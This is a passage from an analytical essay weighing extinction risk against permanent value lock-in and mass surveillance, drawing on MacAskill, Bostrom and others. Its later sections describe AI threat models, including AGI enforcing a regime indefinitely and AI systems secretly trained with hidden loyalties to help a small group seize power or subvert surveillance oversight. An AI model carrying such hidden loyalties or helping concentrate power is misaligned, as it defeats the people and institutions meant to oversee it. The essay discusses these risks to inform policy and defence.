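The reply fails when nobody has the power to change course. Under a permanent dictatorship, or an AI that kept humans much as people keep pandas, *c* would be close to zero. Jonas's case for putting existence first has the same weakness, because it relies on the hope that survival will always offer humanity a new chance.

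Even a society that could change course might not want to. If most of the suffering fell on animals or digital minds, the people in charge might benefit from it and not want to stop it. The subjects of the mild dictatorship might have learned from childhood to approve of it. Some harm would also come too early to undo. If the loss reached 100 before the bad future ended, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, no better than extinction, even if that future were certain to end.

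## Weighing extinction risk against permanent lock-in

Survivors could not repair a bad future if someone had made it permanent. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, so a government might accept a few harsh decades to avoid extinction. But some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could make a regime, a constitution or a set of values last as long as civilisation, which they call lock-in. If they are right, a policy that prevents extinction by locking in a worse society harms every later generation, and a government has to weigh that permanent harm against the permanent loss from extinction.

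### How lock-in could happen

Dictatorships end or change course when dictators die, their successors want different things, or foreign rivals overthrow them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, could remove these limits on how long a regime can pursue its goals. They think a regime could use AGI to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

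MacAskill explains the procedure in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. A country or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then build every police and military robot to obey the constitution, accept the AGI's rulings on unclear points, and stop anyone from making robots with other loyalties. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. The enforcing AI systems would keep learning and their goals might drift, so the regime would periodically reload the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

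The outcome depends heavily on the training, because an AGI with slightly wrong goals would preserve the wrong constitution just as reliably. The method doesn't require a single world power, since two rival countries could use it to enforce a treaty indefinitely, as long as each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to confirm what they would do.

Other technologies could help a regime last. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers, the copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have grown old. A government that could design the preferences of new people and new AI systems might not need surveillance, because its subjects would sincerely approve of its rule.

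Lock-in could also come from the way people divide up space. Stars are so far apart that whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that a target light years away would be hard to hit, and that defenders could shield themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources before an attacker could take them. If defenders do have this advantage, the first owners could keep their territory, and their values, indefinitely. If territory went to whoever claimed it first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would end up with nearly everything, and if it were auctioned, the richest would. The defenders' advantage is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet, and earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, did not last.

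A regime could begin locking itself in before it had any of these tools. A world government that was secure for only ten years could use them to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive moment could come well before anyone builds an AGI that enforces a constitution, and emergency rule accepted to prevent extinction could become permanent even if it began without that technology.

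The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and prevents change. In the other, nobody is in charge, but long competition in a stable universe makes the "fittest" values the most common. Refusing to create a world government would avoid only the takeover. Competition might still lead to a permanent state that hardly anyone would have chosen, so a government can't assume that rejecting a harsh safety policy would prevent lock-in.

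MacAskill's essay is part of his series *Better Futures*. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, he argues in the series that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring its survival, because the best futures are a narrow target that people could easily miss. He expects about a third of the variance in how good the future could be to disappear this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

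### The wash-out objection

Many philosophers share Hutchinson's doubt that attempts to shape the distant future will last. They expect most effects other than extinction to wash out, as later generations undo them or unrelated events swamp them. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Mogensen thought that efforts to improve values and institutions were far more likely to wash out than efforts to prevent extinction, unless some lock-in event was coming. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen said he hadn't thought about it much, but his gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, and neither of them offered a calculation.

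Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, calculates that if a good deed has a 50% chance of losing its effect each century, the chance that it is still doing good after a billion years is 1 in 2 to the power of ten million. He then assumes, much more generously, that within 10,000 years humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values, and that afterwards the chance of losing these gains is only 1% per million years. The chance that they last a billion years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

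The result depends almost entirely on the rate at which the system preserving the gains would fail. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI with backups could keep this to 1% per billion years or less. Schwitzgebel is sceptical of such systems, because a rigid world government might be unable to respond to a danger its designers had not foreseen, and because he doubts that the present generation could bind intelligent, creative descendants for ever. His argument seems a good reason to doubt that any constitution would last a billion years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would last ten thousand.

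His argument also gives survival no special status, because he applies it to preventing extinction too. He recommends looking perhaps a thousand years ahead. Over that period, a world dictatorship that collapsed after 200 years would do a fifth of the harm of one that lasted throughout, while extinction this century would destroy nearly everything. A government planning on that timescale therefore still has reason to fear both extinction and lock-in, but it can give less weight to regimes that are likely to fall.

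Christian Tarsney models the same doubt by comparing two ways to spend $1 million (Global Priorities Institute, *Summary*). Public health programmes in developing countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe, but some later event could cancel the difference it made. Tarsney's conclusions in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) are mixed, so his models don't show that long-term effects are negligible.

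MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction has lasting effects, as the sceptics claim, this supports a narrower rule than maxipok. The narrower rule is to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then lose its priority, since an AI that killed everybody would probably build a civilisation of its own. A sceptic who calls the takeover a long-term disaster has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. But anyone who can make that comparison has little reason to deny that a free human civilisation can be compared with an authoritarian one.

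### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi separate two ways in which an action can improve the future. They compare the action with a baseline in which the time or money is simply wasted. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With the action, these become *P*₁ and *K*₁. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's impact is

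(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The term (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀) is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In their example, a strong world government removes this century's 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the whole future 5% less valuable. *P* therefore rises from 0.99 to 1, and *K* falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the expected value of the future falls by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95. The world government is still the right choice under Maxipok, because only the existential impact counts.

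A bigger future multiplies the expected value of both options by the same factor, so Bostrom's enormous numbers don't make the world government the better choice. But the example assumes the authoritarian control is permanent. Suppose it has only a probability *p* of lasting, and otherwise ends so early that it does negligible harm. The expected value with the world government is then 1 − 0.05*p*, which is above 0.99 whenever *p* is below 20%. Anyone who thinks *p* is that low should therefore support the world government, even if they accept the example's other assumptions.

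The result also depends on the danger lasting only a century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity's chance of surviving all six without the world government would be 0.99⁶, or about 0.941. In a very long future, nearly all the value comes after those centuries, so the world government's 0.95 would be slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi are right that maxipok can recommend the wrong policy, but a defender of the world government could reasonably question the assumption that the terrorist threat ends after a hundred years.

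### Dichotomy

A permanent 5% loss is impossible if every future is either superb or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call the claim that futures divide this way "Dichotomy" and treat it as the main defence of maxipok. According to Dichotomy, the possible values of the future cluster near zero and at some very high level, with very little in between, and no action can put the future anywhere else. If differences within each cluster are also small, almost the only way to improve the future is to make the good cluster more likely, which means reducing existential risk. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the quality of likely futures varies continuously.

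One argument for Dichotomy is that any fairly good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls an object that passes close enough to a planet into orbit or down to the surface, while one further out escapes. In the same way, a society that achieved 1% of the possible value might be bound to reach 90% eventually. They object that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. Free people could also make moral mistakes that nobody ever corrected, or find that earlier decisions prevented them from changing course.

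A more interesting version of the argument comes from economics. A tenth house adds much less to its owner's happiness than the first, but a tenth hospital may save as many lives as the first. As people become vastly richer, even those who care only a little about doing good might therefore spend almost all their extra wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People who do spend their wealth on moral causes may also be wrong about morality and use it, for example, to fill the universe with temples to their god.

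Alternatively, a near-perfect future might be easy to reach because things can only get so good. MacAskill and Assadi describe a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace on a restored Earth. They would not give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Refusing that gamble implies only that the peaceful future has more than a thousandth of the value of the better one, but most people would probably refuse much better odds too.

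To represent such a limit, they let value rise with total wellbeing towards a ceiling, as the function tanh does. If total wellbeing is 5 on some scale, its value is tanh(5), or 0.99991. Cutting wellbeing by 5%, to 4.75, lowers its value only to 0.99985. If value works like this, the world government is well worth accepting, because it removes a 1% risk of extinction and barely reduces value.

But if the ceiling is too high, most futures will fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the world may already be close to it and a long future adds little. There is also a difficulty if the universe contains many alien civilisations, because any difference that humans make is then a tiny part of the total. A tiny section of a curve is almost a straight line, so a 5% loss would again count as roughly a 5% loss.

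Suffering is a worse problem for this defence. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hell with ten times as many victims would be about ten times as bad, so badness, unlike goodness, would have no limit. They estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is already close to the limit on goodness, but a hell gets worse with every star system it fills, then even a 1 in 10²² chance of the largest hell would outweigh all the good that survival could bring. Extinction would then be the better outcome under a theory meant to put survival first.

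The remaining defence is that a few things may be extraordinarily valuable. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. A society devoted to making valorium might be thousands of times better than any other, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison.

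Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that anyone should give up ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of their life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. They admit, though, that human preferences may be a poor guide. People can die in minutes, but nothing in a few minutes could benefit their genes as much, so they evolved to feel terrible pain without equally intense joy. Other kinds of mind might be capable of far greater joy.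 MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided whether valorium exists.

Even if it does, different groups may divide the universe between them. Suppose a group that makes valorium controls 30% of space and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, so the future is about 30% as good as it could be. Raising the group's share to 31% would be an enormous gain, but it would not prevent an existential catastrophe. This argument is convincing if there are only a few groups. If there were millions, their differences might average out, leaving the total value much the same whatever anyone did today. Preventing extinction before the division would then again be the main way to affect the future.

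Uncertainty also weakens the argument from Dichotomy. Suppose officials think Dichotomy has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the world government's restrictions make almost no difference to the value of the future, and if it is false, they reduce that value by 5%. The expected loss is 2.5%, which is more than the 1% gain from removing the risk. The officials would have to be more than 80% confident in Dichotomy to prefer the world government. If the control has only a 40% chance of lasting, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 5% = 1%, which equals the gain.

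This reasoning assumes that the same amount is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be far better in a world with valorium, even a small chance of such a world might dominate the decision. MacAskill and Assadi reply that, by this argument, the most extreme theories would always dominate, which is the problem of fanaticism again, this time about what is valuable. Someone who gives extra weight to the theory that valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods should give even more weight to the theory that it is a hundred thousand times better, unless that theory is at least a hundred times less likely.

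### The largest loss that survival can justify

The world government was a bad bargain partly because it removed such a small risk. Suppose instead that a policy raises the chance of survival from *P* to *Q* and permanently lowers the value of the future by a fraction *L*. If extinction is worth 0 and the undamaged future is worth 1, the expected value is *P* without the policy and *Q*(1 − *L*) with it. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if

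*L* < 1 − *P*/*Q*.

| Chance of survival without the policy | Chance with the policy | Permanent loss must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 95% | 96% | 1% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |

Raising humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points justifies losing up to 11% of the future's value if that chance starts at 80%, and up to 50% if it starts at 10%. In the second case, the increase doubles the chance that there will be any future at all, so halving that future's value would leave the expected value unchanged.

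A person who thinks extinction is very likely can therefore defend huge sacrifices without giving survival lexical priority. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving AI, and that a harsh worldwide regime would raise it to 50%. They should support the regime even if it would permanently destroy three-quarters of the future's value. Someone who thinks humanity already has a 99% chance should reject the regime if it would destroy even 2% of that value. These two people may value liberty equally and disagree only about the danger. If so, better evidence about the risk might bring them closer together, but arguing about the importance of freedom probably won't.

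The acceptable loss can also never exceed 1 − *P*, the risk of extinction without the policy, because no policy can raise the chance of survival above 100%. If that risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even a policy that made extinction impossible could not justify a permanent loss of more than 5%. If the risk is 99.99%, as Yampolskiy estimates, an effective policy could justify almost any regime better than extinction. LeCun's estimate is so low that a permanent loss of one part in ten thousand would be too much.

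A high extinction risk does not justify a harsh regime by itself, because the regime also has to work. If it raised the chance of survival only from 10% to 11%, the largest acceptable loss would be about 9%. One commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, thought the main problem with maxipok was that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing on is safer. *Q* is therefore a guess and might even be lower than *P*.

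The table also assumes that nothing of value would follow extinction, which MacAskill questions in his Forethought essay. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. The figures in the last column of the table would then shrink to a quarter. The world government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the future's value by less than 0.25%, and even the rise from 10% to 50% would justify a loss of only 20%.

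In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen found it plausible that a culture like humanity's would be very unlikely to evolve again on Earth. The adjustment is also irrelevant to anyone who cares about human beings in particular, not just about whether some civilisation exists. But someone who defends a harsh regime by counting 10¹⁶ future lives can't easily refuse to count the lives of other intelligent beings.

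### Replies to the paper

When MacAskill and Assadi posted a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that it makes little sense to call maxipok false, because it is a rule of thumb, which can sometimes give the wrong answer and still be the best one available. He also thinks the paper argues against a much stronger claim than maxipok's supporters needed to accept, and then recommends other priorities without showing that people who pursued them would do better. His objections appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*.

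The paper does sharpen the rule considerably. In its version, whenever the stakes for the far future are highest, any action with nearly the best overall impact must also have close to the best existential impact. For example, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. MacAskill and Assadi say this formulation is their own, but Cotton-Barratt is right that refuting it doesn't give donors a better rule. His objection is less helpful to a government considering a particular world government or surveillance treaty, which can try to estimate the permanent loss directly and so has less need for a rule of thumb.

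Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already try to avoid them. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

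If he is right, the disagreement about the world government could disappear. Suppose the 5% loss is really a 5% chance that the government will turn into a permanent tyranny of no value. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is then 99% without the government and 95% with it, so maxipok also counts against the government. The size of that chance is a separate question, but it is easy to account for under maxipok.

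Maxipok gives the wrong answer only when a loss is too big to be worth the extra safety but too small to count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of the future's value, then in the world government example this includes every certain loss between 1% and 90%. Nobody has good evidence about how many lock-ins would fall in this range, but a somewhat authoritarian constitution and an unfair division of space seem natural examples. Officials who proposed a permanent safety regime would presumably aim for something like that constitution, not a worthless tyranny. Maxipok is therefore least reliable for the kind of trade between liberty and safety that a government is most likely to consider openly.

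Another difficulty is political. At Tremlett's symposium, a participant suggested that far more people would help prevent extinction than help steer the values of the distant future. MacAskill agreed, but thought the neglect of the second problem was a reason for altruists to work on it. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", a view he himself called cynical and oversimplified.

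John's remark suggests how *L* differs from *P* and *Q* in the break-even formula. *P* and *Q* are predictions that people with opposite politics could in principle agree on, but *L* depends on what makes a society good. A liberal might count the decline of cultural diversity under a world government as a 5% loss, while someone who shared the new government's creed might count it as a gain. Rulers who wanted to lock in their own values could describe almost any regime as a safety measure with a very small *L*.

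Partly for this reason, it is safer to delay lock-in than to choose its content. MacAskill and Assadi propose clauses that would require countries to renew major treaties, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and international limits on computing power to give people more time before AGI arrives. They think altruists should pay attention to any event in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. Slowing it might also make extinction less likely, in which case the two goals would not conflict. A halt to AI development could both delay lock-in and reduce extinction risk, provided that its enforcers gave up their powers when it ended.

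## Weighing extinction risk against surveillance and concentrated power

Officials who enforced a worldwide halt might refuse to give up their powers when it ended. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, the world government causes a known loss of 5%, but real governments would have to decide without knowing whether a safety system would stay mild or become a tyranny. Bostrom made the best-known argument that the world might need such a system anyway, though he did not conclude that anyone should build it.

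### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Balls can't be put back, because technologies can't be un-invented. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than particular care.

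Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" changes one fact about physics. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In the example, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

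Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

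"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold this far below extinction because even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent disasters on that scale. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe. A government that gives priority only to preventing extinction would need evidence for a still stricter version, in which the result is extinction. The easy bombs would ruin cities and perhaps end industrial life, but they would probably leave many survivors.

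Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | How the disaster happens | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states or companies have strong reasons to do something disastrous | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for private gain | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
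| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

In a note, Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a version of the type 2a danger, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with type 2a dangers, and thinks it could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

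AI would become a type 1 danger if small groups could build, or misuse, a system capable of killing everyone. The argument for monitoring whole populations therefore depends on how cheap dangerous AI becomes. While building it requires enormous data centres, an agreement among a few states and companies could cover nearly everyone able to do so. If dozens of states and other groups gain the ability, as most of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expect, the agreement would have to cover far more people.

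### Why deterrence and secrecy may fail

Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is someone no threat of punishment would stop. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

Secrecy has a different weakness, which he illustrates with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard would have persuaded few people without explaining the danger, but every explanation would have spread the secret. Even if the American government had closed every university physics department, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. If 300 people know such a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99³⁰⁰,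 or about 5%. Scientists abroad could also make the same discovery independently.

A government could try to control the ingredients instead. This works for enriched uranium but not for glass, metal or batteries. It could also try to stop technological progress, but Bostrom thinks that would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He prefers slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he advises scientists not to work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers. But if destruction remains easier than defence, such steps only delay the danger.

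Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. If the number needed to devastate civilisation is anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, then devastation is certain with 10,000 willing attackers and still about 92% likely with 5,000, because far fewer than 5,000 would be enough in most cases.

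Bostrom concludes that only two general remedies remain: policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Preventing the use of a single biological weapon that could kill billions would require both, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

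This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on the case against each alternative. A cheap vaccine or better protective equipment could also end a vulnerability, and Bostrom accepts that this can happen. His argument for extreme surveillance applies only to dangers for which no adequate defence arrives in time, and nobody knows how many such dangers there are.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as a mostly random draw from an urn. He argues that new technologies depend on older ones, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which, like the technology trees in strategy games. They could then identify the catastrophic inventions, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid developing them. He compares this to calling a mechanic who knows how a car's parts fit together, instead of replacing or monitoring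 every part.

Mapping seems worth trying, but it has two problems. Ćirković reminds sceptics that great experts have wrongly called things impossible, as Orville Wright did when he said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. Such mistakes show that mapping might succeed despite the doubts, but also that experts can badly misjudge their own field. A good map would also show malicious people where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself add to the danger by spreading harmful information.

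### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most indoor spaces.

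The system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, but he thinks falling costs for cameras, data storage and computing may soon make such a system affordable. It might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

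Harm to innocent people would probably be a bigger problem than the expense. Even if the AI wrongly flagged each person only once every ten years, it would produce 800 million false alarms a year, or more than two million a day. Officers could dismiss most of them quickly, but after a real attack they would be under pressure not to. Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs had already destroyed several great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

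In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance, though readers often take it as a proposal to build the Panopticon. He claims that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour both, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. Anyone who accepts his claim should still be somewhat more willing to support surveillance than before.

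### Objections to a monitoring state

Hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people, though the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. No non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, and Bostrom gives no data for his figure of one such person in a million. If there were only ten worldwide, easily made nuclear bombs would destroy at most a few cities, which would not devastate civilisation in his sense, but ten people would be more than enough to release a disease that could kill billions. The rarity of such people is therefore reassuring about weapons that kill thousands or even millions at a time, but not about one that could kill billions in a single use.

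Ćirković objects that the number of such people isn't fixed and that totalitarian rule increases it. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade Earth. A worldwide police state might produce more people like her, so he recommends fighting totalitarianism and deradicalising its followers.

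A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, though the mechanism is believable. By Bostrom's reasoning, the effect on the overall risk might also be small. If halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling that number should not raise it by much more, and a system that caught nearly all of them would still be worthwhile. The objection is much stronger against an oppressive system that creates enemies without reliably stopping them.

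The monitoring state could also cause the disaster, as Bostrom discusses in a note. Today a ruler who killed a large part of the population would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Neither threat would restrain a ruler whose AI police could put down any resistance and whose robots could do the work. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would also have less to gain from killing, since the police would already make the regime secure and automation would make everyone cheap to support. That reduces the danger from a merely selfish ruler, but not from one who hates a particular group.

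A world government would create what Bostrom calls a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that would prove them wrong, and there would be nobody outside their rule to show a better way to live. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. It also expects voters to know even less about a world government's policies than about their own country's.

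Emergency powers are also hard to take back. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a less scrupulous government took office. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

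### Stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government created to prevent doomsday could easily be worse than the risks it was meant to address. In a post at Econlib (2008), he quotes his chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He found it especially frightening that one might emerge because "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government".

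Caplan's explanation of why totalitarian states have ended so far is more useful than the number. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that such states depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about them, or it will fall dangerously behind its rivals. What they learn demoralises them, and sooner or later one of them reforms the system. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

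Advanced AI could remove both obstacles. An AI that enforced a constitution indefinitely, as the previous section described, would need no human successor. A worldwide safety regime would leave people no freer country to compare with their own. The regime could also suppress technological change without falling behind a rival, and the danger from new technology would give it an excuse to do so.

Caplan admits his 5% estimate involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. His broader lesson, that "moderation and inaction are underrated", comes partly from comparing countries that did nothing about poverty and slowly grew rich with countries that waged total war on it and starved. This is a weak analogy for extinction, because a country that neglects poverty for a decade can try something else in the next. It better fits dangers that build slowly enough for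 people to change their minds. His warning about world government does not depend on the analogy, and applies even if the doomsday worries are justified.

### AI-enabled coups

Tyranny could arise without a world government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country that is now democratic. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many coups fail because too few of them cooperate. If AI systems could do these jobs, the plotters would need fewer people to cooperate.

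The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military and government AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve them, and the loyalty could pass to later systems they help build. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons that nobody else can match. The paper recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful systems.

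These dangers apply to plans to make AI safer by centralising it. A single worldwide project would, by design, give the people in charge exclusive access to the most capable AI. If the same project supplied the AI that analysed everyone's recordings, a hidden loyalty in one system could affect surveillance in every country. Bostrom imagines supervisors watching the freedom officers, but they would be no protection if their AI tools had the same loyalty. Sharing control among several institutions would reduce the risk of a coup, though it could also give more people the chance to steal or misuse a dangerous system.

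### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues against the obvious compromise, which is to build the Panopticon only after somebody discovers a black ball, because governments could not build it in time. Building a reliable system would take many years, and so would winning political support for it. A biology laboratory might publish a paper one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to use the result for mass murder, which would leave hours or days to respond.

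International agreements take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom calls the reply that a more obvious danger would create more political will shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation.

He therefore considers building the capacity in advance but hardly using it. Several independent bodies might each have to give permission before anyone could see a recording, and software could reveal only what an investigation needed. He also argues that starting early might make totalitarianism less likely, because a system designed carefully in calm times could prevent governments from throwing together a much worse one in a panic.

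This reply is convincing about dangers that give no warning, but it applies less well to the most advanced AI. Training a leading system takes months and a lot of specialised equipment, so governments have more notice than they would after a laboratory published a recipe for a disease. They could also monitor chips and data centres without recording anyone's private life. But once somebody publishes a dangerous system, thousands of people may have copies by the end of the day.

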